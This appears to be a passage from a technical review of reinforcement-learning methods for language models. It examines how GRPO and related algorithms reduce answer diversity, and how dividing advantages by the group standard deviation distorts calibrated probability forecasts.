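Lochab and colleagues simulated this with 20 outputs, three of them correct, and 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested three ratios between the starting probabilities of the correct answers, each with five random seeds. With ratios of 4:2:1 and 1.5:1.2:1, the answer that started out most likely came to dominate in every run. The entropy of the distribution over correct answers ended at about 16% of its maximum for the first ratio and 32% for the second. With equal starting probabilities, the policy still collapsed in every run, onto one answer in three runs and onto each of the others once. The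 total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so a plot of the reward would not have shown the collapse.

Their description of the last stage as irreversible is somewhat too strong. They argue that an answer with a probability far below $1/K$ rarely appears in a group and so gets no update. But an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and gets a full update when it does. Recovery is slow, and the larger updates to competing answers work against it.

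### Which steps depend on the group

Lochab and colleagues describe this process for GRPO, but most of it does not depend on comparing answers within a group. The pushes in the table come from the exact gradient of the expected reward, which REINFORCE and RLOO also follow on average. Any method that samples from the current policy sees common answers more often than rare ones, and any finite sample can break a tie. Every method in the simulation used group-relative advantages, so the results cannot show that these advantages matter.

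Subtracting the group mean helps preserve variety when every response in a group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero and the update stops. Without a baseline, each correct response would still get an advantage of $+1$, and chance differences in how often each one appeared would keep moving probability between them. This may partly explain why, in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, entropy fell much further under RAFT++, which trains only on accepted responses, than under GRPO.

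Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the speed of the process on a single prompt, at least in large groups. Across many prompts, it gives extra weight to those the policy nearly always solves. Updates on these prompts can add little accuracy, but they still favour the most common correct answers. Lochab and colleagues tested FGRPO, which instead reduces the weight of easy prompts. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average pass@64 of three models by 1.5 to 3.2 points and lowered their single-attempt accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Updates on easy prompts therefore seem to contribute to the loss of variety, though a run without the division would be a more direct test.

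How much training favors common answers also depends on how each update changes the policy's probabilities. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) compares the ordinary gradient with the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution rather than its parameters. Under the natural gradient, the change in an answer's score depends on its advantage but not on its probability, so equally rewarded answers keep the same relative probabilities. Neither calculation matches a language model exactly, because its responses share parameters and reinforcing one solution also reinforces similar ones. The 20-answer example can therefore show only the direction of the effect.

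*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective and proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. A correct answer with a 1% probability then gets 40 times the reward of one with a 40% probability, which cancels the difference in how often they appear. This correction is easy to apply when the outcomes are single letters, but much harder when an outcome is a family of long solutions that use the same method.

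### What the KL penalty preserves

Many developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy from collapsing. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, as described earlier, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the ratio between any two responses under this policy:

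$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=e^{(R(y)-R(y'))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

With graded rewards, a small difference in reward can make one response far more likely than another. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. That policy would therefore give only the top-scoring response.

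If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is one and the probabilities of the two responses keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. *SAGE* (2026) calls this the suppression of low-density responses, but the term is misleading for correct ones. On a prompt that the reference model sometimes gets wrong, the best policy raises the probability of every correct response, rare or common, by the same factor.

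With a right-or-wrong checker, the penalty's ideal solution does not explain a loss of variety relative to the starting model. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, across several values of $\beta$, the model settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model was more likely to output. The ideal solution would have kept the starting model's ratio between the two numbers, so the runs that settled on 2 must have moved away from it. Sampling and optimisation are more likely causes of the lost variety than the ideal solution.

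A network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a small $\beta$ then drives the policy towards collapse. If no reachable policy is always correct and also keeps the reference model's variety, the optimiser has to trade one for the other, and $\beta$ sets the balance. With $\beta=0.001$, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% offsets an increase of 9 in the KL divergence, which is about the increase caused by concentrating on one of 8,000 equally likely correct answers. The penalty would therefore allow the policy to lose nearly all its variety for a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

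This also helps settle a dispute about the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the "reverse" form used by most methods, which averages over the policy's own responses, because minimising it tends to pick out one peak of a distribution with several. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to match the whole distribution, and that a sufficiently flexible policy can match several peaks by minimising either form. A penalty in the "forward" form, which averages over the reference model's responses, has a different ideal solution, but it also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded responses unchanged.

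As described earlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as replacing the penalty weight $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. With a right-or-wrong checker, this changes how strongly training favours correct answers over wrong ones, but not the ideal ratio between two correct answers. With graded rewards, it affects variety directly. Suppose two equally likely responses have scores one standard deviation apart and $\beta$ is 0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the better response should become 1.28 times as likely as the other without the division, and about 70 billion times as likely with it. If the standard deviation is 1, the ratio is 70 billion either way. Nearly equal scores would otherwise help preserve variety, and the division removes that protection. As Hwang and Hwang note, the standard deviation also falls as a policy concentrates, so the penalty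 weakens when it would be most useful.

The effect may be small in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with a learned reward model. By one measure, the number of distinct kinds of answer averaged 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation made no detectable difference to variety in this experiment.

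Their own method, MARA, raises the rewards of rare good answers. It takes the good response $z$ that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good response $y$ a reward of

$$R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

All good responses then have the same probability in the ideal solution. The bonus is small. With $\beta=0.01$, it adds 0.07 for a response a thousand times rarer than $z$. In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced both about equally often. In chat, the number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. MARA also scored higher than GRPO or RLOO on a reward model not used in training, but it did not improve a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning.

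### Evidence from many attempts

The usual evidence for lost variety comes from pass@$k$. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of the trained version at 128 attempts.

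Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. For each model, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly in a grade-school set. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

They then re-implemented six algorithms on one code base, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The six included GRPO, RLOO, DAPO, REINFORCE++ and PPO, which uses a learned value model. For each trained model, the researchers subtracted its single-attempt accuracy from the untrained model's pass@256. On held-out problems from the same source, this gap ranged only from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, and the trained models' pass@256 scores also differed little. This is the most direct evidence that group-relative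 advantages are not the main cause of the narrowing.

Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@$k$ only slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of its intended effect. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to match the untrained model's entropy, recovered only part of the loss.

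However, pass@$k$ does not measure variety within one prompt, because a policy that always gives the same correct answer to a problem has a perfect pass@$k$ on it. Pass@$k$ falls when a policy stops solving some problems altogether. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If, after training, it always solves one and never solves the other, both figures become 50%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of change, with more problems solved nearly every time and more never solved.

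Replacing one correct answer with another therefore cannot lower pass@$k$ on the same prompt. It could lower pass@$k$ on other prompts if the policy drops a method that is redundant on most problems but necessary on a few. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell even on the training problems, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Following the exact gradient on any one of these problems would have raised its success rate, so the losses must have come from updates on other problems or from noise.

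He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked at which correct answers training reinforces. They found that GRPO rarely increases the probability of correct solutions that the policy considers unlikely. They say that this bias does not come from GRPO's loss function, which does not favour likely solutions, and suspect the optimiser. To counteract it, they rank the $K$ responses in a group from most to least likely and give a correct response the reward

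$$1-0.25\,\frac{K-\text{rank}}{K}.$$

In a group of eight responses, a correct response gets a reward of 1 if it is the least likely and 0.78 if it is the most likely. Wrong responses still get 0, so any correct response gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

More recent work questions whether the limit Yue and colleagues found is general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The choice of objective also matters, since in the results described earlier, MaxRL's lead over GRPO was larger with many attempts per problem.

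### Rewarding or protecting rare correct answers

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, UCPO, leaves the total advantage of a group's correct responses unchanged but moves some of it towards the less likely ones. If a group has $n$ correct responses, response $i$ gets $n w_i$ times its usual advantage, with

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j 1/\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}.$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.2. If a group has two correct responses and one is four times as likely as the other, the more likely one gets 0.88 times its usual advantage and the other gets 1.12 times. In the simulation with three correct answers, this kept the policy close to an even split among them. An entropy bonus over all 20 outputs also preserved variety, but partly by making wrong answers more likely.

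The language-model experiments used 10,000 competition problems, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks with one attempt and with 64 attempts.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion: pass@1 / pass@64 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus in the objective | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
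| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| Training directly on pass@$k$ | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models, but lost two points of single-attempt accuracy on the smallest and almost none on the others. Its correct solutions also shared fewer equations. On average, the fraction of expressions unique to one solution was 0.215, compared with 0.182 for GRPO and 0.154 for the entropy bonus in the objective. The largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark was 13 points, or four of 30 problems, on the 2024 AIME competition with the Qwen2.5 model. The table compares only trained models, so it shows that UCPO preserved more variety than GRPO, but not how much either lost.

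Quantile Advantage Estimation is designed to control entropy by using a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of their mean. With 0/1 rewards, that quantile is normally 0 or 1. Suppose the method uses the 40% quantile of a group of eight. With one correct response, the baseline is 0, so the correct response gets $+1$ and the wrong ones get 0. With seven correct responses, the baseline is 1, so the wrong response gets $-1$ and the correct ones get 0. On easy prompts, this stops direct reinforcement of answers that are already common.

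But a baseline can change the expected update only if it depends on the response it applies to. Replacing one response in a large group rarely moves a quantile baseline, so before any division the expected update is nearly the same as with the group mean and still tends to favour common correct answers. Any lasting effect on entropy would have to come from lower noise, the division, or clipping and repeated steps on the same batch.

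The weight a bonus needs also depends on where it enters the calculation. Hwang and Hwang study training without labels, in which the reward goes to responses that agree with the group's majority answer and so favours collapse by design. In their model of the process, a bonus for rare answers that is added to the reward before dividing by the standard deviation prevents collapse if its weight exceeds $1/\log(K-1)$, or 0.37 for groups of $K = 16$. A bonus added after the division needs two to three times that weight. When they tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1.

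### Why the group mean cancels a diversity bonus

Another approach rewards a response for differing from the rest of its group. The reward then depends on the other responses, so the result of Gao and colleagues described earlier applies. Subtracting the group mean weights a response's effect on the others' rewards by $-1/(K-1)$ instead of $+1$.

Suppose each response gets a bonus equal to its average distance from the others. If a response moves away from the group, its own bonus rises, and the other responses' bonuses rise by the same amount in total. The gradient of the group's average reward counts both gains, so the bonus has a weight of 2. With the group mean subtracted, the weight is $1-\frac{1}{K-1}$. The fraction that survives is

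$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)},$$

which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half, however large the group. In a group of two, both responses have the same distance from each other and so the same bonus, which subtracting the mean removes entirely. A baseline from outside the group would keep exactly half.

If the bonus is simply added to the reward, developers could multiply its weight by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two. If the reward instead multiplies a response's quality by its distance from the others, as in a method called DARLING, no multiplier works in general, because the two responses in a pair gain different amounts from the same distance.

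Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. If $R(\mathcal G)$ is the total reward of the group and $R(\mathcal G\setminus y_k)$ is the total recomputed without response $k$, the advantage is

$$A_k=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus y_k).$$

Suppose a group has three copies of answer A and one of answer B. Each response has quality 1 and gets a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that differ from it. Each A then gets a reward of 1.33 and B gets 2, for a total of 6. Without B, the three identical answers would total 3, so B's advantage is $6-\frac43\times3=2$, where the factor 4/3 adjusts for the smaller group. Without one of the A's, the remaining answers would total 5, so each A's advantage is −0.67. Subtracting the group mean instead gives B only 0.5 and each A −0.17. These values are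 closer to zero partly because of a harmless factor of 3/4 for a group of four, and partly because two thirds of the bonus is lost.

When the reward uses pairwise distances, the program has already computed everything the correction needs, so no extra model calls are required. In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

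The clearest test used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many samples would match the survey. The reward was twice the share of people who gave the sampled answer, minus the share of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. In a group of two, both responses get the same penalty for matching, so the penalty cancels and only the reward for popular answers remains.

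The table shows the squared error on 510 unseen questions after 200 steps, and the answer shares the theory predicts when people split 60 to 40 on a question. GRPO here uses mean-centred advantages.

| Method | Error | Predicted shares for a 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.197 | – |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.491 | 100 / 0 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.181 | 80 / 20 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.179 | 73 / 27 |
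| REINFORCE, baseline from outside the group | 0.131 | 70 / 30 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.081 | 60 / 40 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.077 | 60 / 40 |

GRPO with groups of two more than doubled the untrained model's error, and on 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples agreed. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help. The error was 0.508 with groups of two and 0.207 with groups of four. The group-mean baseline itself causes the collapse here, although the choice of baseline has no such effect in training on correctness alone.

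The same problem appeared in open-ended writing, with a reward that multiplied a sample's quality by its distance from the rest of the group. For each prompt, the researchers counted how many of ten samples were distinct, and scored the usefulness of the whole set and the quality of the first sample.

| Method | Distinct answers | Usefulness of the set | Quality of the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
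| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Increasing the weight of the diversity term made GRPO's answers more alike, because in a group of two the distance only enlarges the advantage of the better response. Team-GRPO still gave more varied answers when the researchers compared checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so GRPO's larger shift from that model could explain only part of the difference.

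Team-GRPO gives up some quality in the first sample to get a more varied set, so it suits tasks where users see or choose among several answers. It needs a reward that increases with variety, because with an ordinary correctness reward its advantages are identical to RLOO's for groups of three or more, and common correct answers can still displace rare ones.

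## Calibration of stated probabilities

A model can express uncertainty by varying its answers over many samples, as in the survey task, or by stating a probability within one response. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls a stated probability "verbalized confidence", to distinguish it from confidence computed from the model's token probabilities. A stated probability is part of the response, so a reward can depend on it.

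### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by stated probability, usually ten, and compares the average stated probability $c_b$ in each bin with the observed frequency $f_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|f_b-c_b|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin. If a model says 90% a hundred times and is right 70 times, and says 60% a hundred times and is right 60 times, its ECE is 0.10.

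A low ECE does not make predictions useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has an ECE of zero but cannot tell wet days from dry ones. Training therefore uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward for stating the true probability. For a stated probability $q$ and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, the two common ones are

$$\text{Brier: } -(q-y)^2,\qquad \text{log: } y\log q+(1-y)\log(1-q).$$

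If the true probability is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected Brier reward is $-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$. Both this and the expected log reward are highest at $q=p$. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the model states 99% for an event that does not happen, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the log rule. The log penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Papers usually report the Brier score as a loss, so lower is better.

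### What a correctness reward leaves out

A correctness checker gives the same reward to two responses with the same answer, even if one states 60% confidence and the other 99%. The two responses therefore have the same advantage under every method in this report's tables of formulas. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this objective does not penalize an error for being stated confidently. Stated confidence can still change during training, but only as a side effect of optimizing for correctness.

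Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which adds a Brier term. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r=c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the policy maximizes its expected reward by reporting $q=p$, which gives $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This reward increases with $p$, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

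The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a perfect score. Under the log rule, such an answer can still be the better choice even when the correctness term is included. It earns 0, while an honest answer earns less than 0 on average unless its chance of being right exceeds about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight on correctness removes this incentive, because the rule's penalty has no limit.

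They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They trained separate models on mathematics. The classifier in the table is another model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy / ECE | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE |
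|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 | 72.9% / 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 |

The correctness reward did not raise the ECE on the tasks used for training, and on HotpotQA the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. But a model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would also have an ECE of 0.37, since 37% of the answers were wrong. On the six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

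RLCR matched or beat the classifier without using a second model, and it lost almost no accuracy. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward accounts for most of the gain. Giving the same prompt to the correctness-trained model lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis reached 0.09.

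### Predicting random outcomes with GRPO

Training with a proper scoring rule encourages honest probabilities only if the advantages preserve the rule's incentives. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on questions whose outcomes are random even given everything in the prompt. The model stated the probability that the answer was yes, and its reward was the log score of that probability against one observed answer.

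The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of yes answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, the experiment used a table of adjustable scores, one for each possible report from 1% to 99% in each category.

In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted the results of biological experiments in which researchers had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene in human cells. The model estimated the probability that this would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Half the examples were positive, and the genes perturbed in the test set were absent from training. Training ran for 16 passes through the data, with four responses per question.

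AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen negative one. For accuracy, any stated probability above 50% counts as a yes.

| Method | ECE: synthetic / CRISPR | AUROC: synthetic / CRISPR | Accuracy: synthetic / CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 / 0.292 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 / 0.036 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
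| PPO | 0.005 / 0.038 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.002 / 0.040 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |

In the synthetic experiment, GRPO training pushed the stated probability to 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and to 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%. This did not reduce accuracy, which depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below 50%. A plot of accuracy during training would therefore not have shown the problem.

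RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation both compare responses within a group, yet they were as well calibrated as PPO, which uses a learned value function. The division therefore caused GRPO's miscalibration in these experiments, and the comparison within the group did not. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause. In the synthetic task, GRPO's expected calibration error stayed at 0.239 whether the optimiser took one step per batch or ten, and whether the clipping limit was 0.2 or 0.001.

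The CRISPR comparison somewhat disadvantages GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three methods and used the same late checkpoint for GRPO to see what it converges to, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping early would probably have reduced GRPO's overconfidence.

### Why the division favours extreme reports

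When a model states probabilities, dividing by the standard deviation changes which response is best, because the divisor depends on a random outcome that the whole group shares. In the earlier sections, it changed only how fast the model learned on a single prompt, at least in large groups.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and four responses state 68%, 69%, 71% and 72%. The reward is the Brier score. The table shows each response's advantage if the event happens, its advantage if the event does not happen, and the average of the two, weighted 70% and 30%.

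| Stated probability | Mean-centred: happens / does not | Average | Group-normalised: happens / does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | −0.012 / +0.028 | −0.00015 | −1.28 / +1.26 | −0.52 |
| 69% | −0.006 / +0.014 | +0.00015 | −0.62 / +0.64 | −0.24 |
| 71% | +0.006 / −0.014 | +0.00015 | +0.65 / −0.63 | +0.27 |
| 72% | +0.012 / −0.028 | −0.00015 | +1.25 / −1.27 | +0.49 |

With mean-centring alone, the advantages are about 2.3 times as large when the event does not happen, because a miss is penalised more heavily at these probabilities. The event happens about 2.3 times as often as it doesn't, so the two outcomes balance and the average slightly favours the reports nearest 70%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages about the same size for both outcomes. The more frequent outcome then has more influence on the average, so training favours the highest report.

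The general formula needs the standard deviation of the group's scores in each case. Call it $\sigma_1$ if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ if it does not, and let $S(q,y)$ be the score for report $q$ and outcome $y$. In a large group, leaving out terms that are the same for every report, the expected advantage of $q$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean-centred:}\quad & p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0)\\
\text{group-normalised:}\quad & \frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,S(q,1)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,S(q,0)
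\end{aligned}$$

The mean-centred version is the expected score, which is highest at $q=p$. The normalised version is proportional to the expected score for an event with a different probability, $\tilde p$, whose odds are

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

Now suppose that the policy's reports cluster tightly around some value $m$. The spread of the scores is then proportional to how steeply the score changes at $m$. For the Brier score the slopes are $2(1-m)$ if the event happens and $2m$ if it does not, ignoring signs. For the log score they are $1/m$ and $1/(1-m)$. Under both rules,

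$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\approx\frac{m}{1-m},$$

which is the odds of the report itself. The favoured odds are therefore the true odds multiplied by the odds the policy already states.

If the true probability is 70% and the reports cluster around 70%, the favoured odds are $(7/3)^2\approx5.4$, which is a probability of 84.5%. Once the reports cluster around 84.5%, the favoured probability is 92.7%, and after that 96.7%. The reports keep rising towards 100%. If the true probability is below 50%, they move towards zero, and if it is exactly 50%, they don't shift in either direction. This reproduces the pattern in the synthetic experiment.

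The illustration assumes that groups are large, every response has the same information, the reports are close together, and the constant added to the divisor is negligible. If the reports are instead spread evenly over the whole scale, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are equal by symmetry, so there is no distortion. In simulations with a true probability of 70%, Bereket and Leskovec also found that GRPO's advantages were accurate when the policy's reports were evenly spread. The advantages were too favourable to high reports when the policy was concentrated near the truth, and more distorted still when it was overconfident, so the problem grows as the policy converges.

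Their language-model experiment used only the log score, but their simulations showed the same bias with the Brier score, and they conjecture that it affects proper scoring rules in general. The conjecture holds for any smooth proper rule when the reports are tightly clustered. If the true probability is $m$, the expected score must have zero slope at $q=m$, so the score's slopes for the two outcomes must be in the ratio $m/(1-m)$.

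Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation should avoid most of the distortion, because both outcomes then have nearly the same divisor.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The same argument applies less directly to RLCR, because the responses to one question can include both right and wrong answers, and the division then scales both by the same number. The distortion should arise mainly in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, since only the stated confidence varies within those groups.

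Damani and colleagues removed the division from their training, so their results do not show how RLCR performs under standard GRPO. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training on the same reward with the division kept. It also notes that the policy learns only from the confidence values it samples, so a model that nearly always outputs 95% gets little information about the reward for 60%.

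*EmoCaliber* (2025) describes a model that identifies the emotions an image evokes and states its confidence. When the model was trained with a calibration reward under standard GRPO, which includes the division, its stated confidence concentrated above 0.9. Removing the division and switching to a log-likelihood reward fixed this, but the two changes were made together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the division.

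### Events with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with several possible outcomes, such as an election with five candidates. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the group's scores when $k$ happens, then in a large group standard GRPO favours the report

$$\tilde p_k\propto\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

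where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the divisor. This equals the true distribution only if all the spreads are equal. The report is sharper than the truth if the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads. Otherwise it can be flatter, or can shift probability from one outcome to another.

Flattening can occur even with two outcomes. If the true probability is 70% but the reports cluster around 20%, $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is 1/4 and the favoured report is 37%. So the division does not always cause overconfidence at a given step. The proof covers a single update with fixed evidence, but the responses in a real group may be based on different evidence.

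Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The model searched an archive of dated news articles before giving its forecast. The training questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Runs with and without the division used otherwise identical settings. The table shows the results on 230 later events, which the model forecast on several dates. The Brier loss ranges from 0 to 2 when a question has several outcomes.

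| Training reward | Brier loss with the division | Without | Invalid forecasts with the division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 |

Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible score, and they explain about half of the gap in the Brier-reward runs but none of it in the log-reward runs. When Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts, the division still made scores significantly worse under both rewards, but the accuracy of the top-ranked outcome did not differ significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts were too sharp, as in the two-outcome experiments. The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division appears to have been worse than no training.

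### Forecasting models trained without the division

Developers of forecasting models began dropping the division before there was a theory of the problem. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. They argue that an overconfident forecaster makes many small gains and a few very large losses, and that normalising each question's rewards hides how large those losses are.

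With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. Some questions have near-certain answers, so an extreme forecast is not necessarily an error. These shares therefore show the direction of the effect better than the amount of miscalibration.

Removing the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or break into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and enlarged the training set with 100,000 generated questions. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training and 0.043 for the market's prices. A version trained with ReMax, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide, had an ECE of 0.062 with seven forecasts combined per question.

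The log score also works without the division. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used it with mean-centred advantages to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 questions generated from news. The ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.104 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and from 0.173 to 0.060 on newly generated questions. The paper did not include a matching run with the division, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown.

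Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model that names an outcome and states its probability. They did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because doing so can destabilise training when rewards vary little. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, as expected. Rewarding only their version of the Brier score, which is the same as the RLCR reward, hurt exploration on hard questions, so they added a further reward for accuracy.

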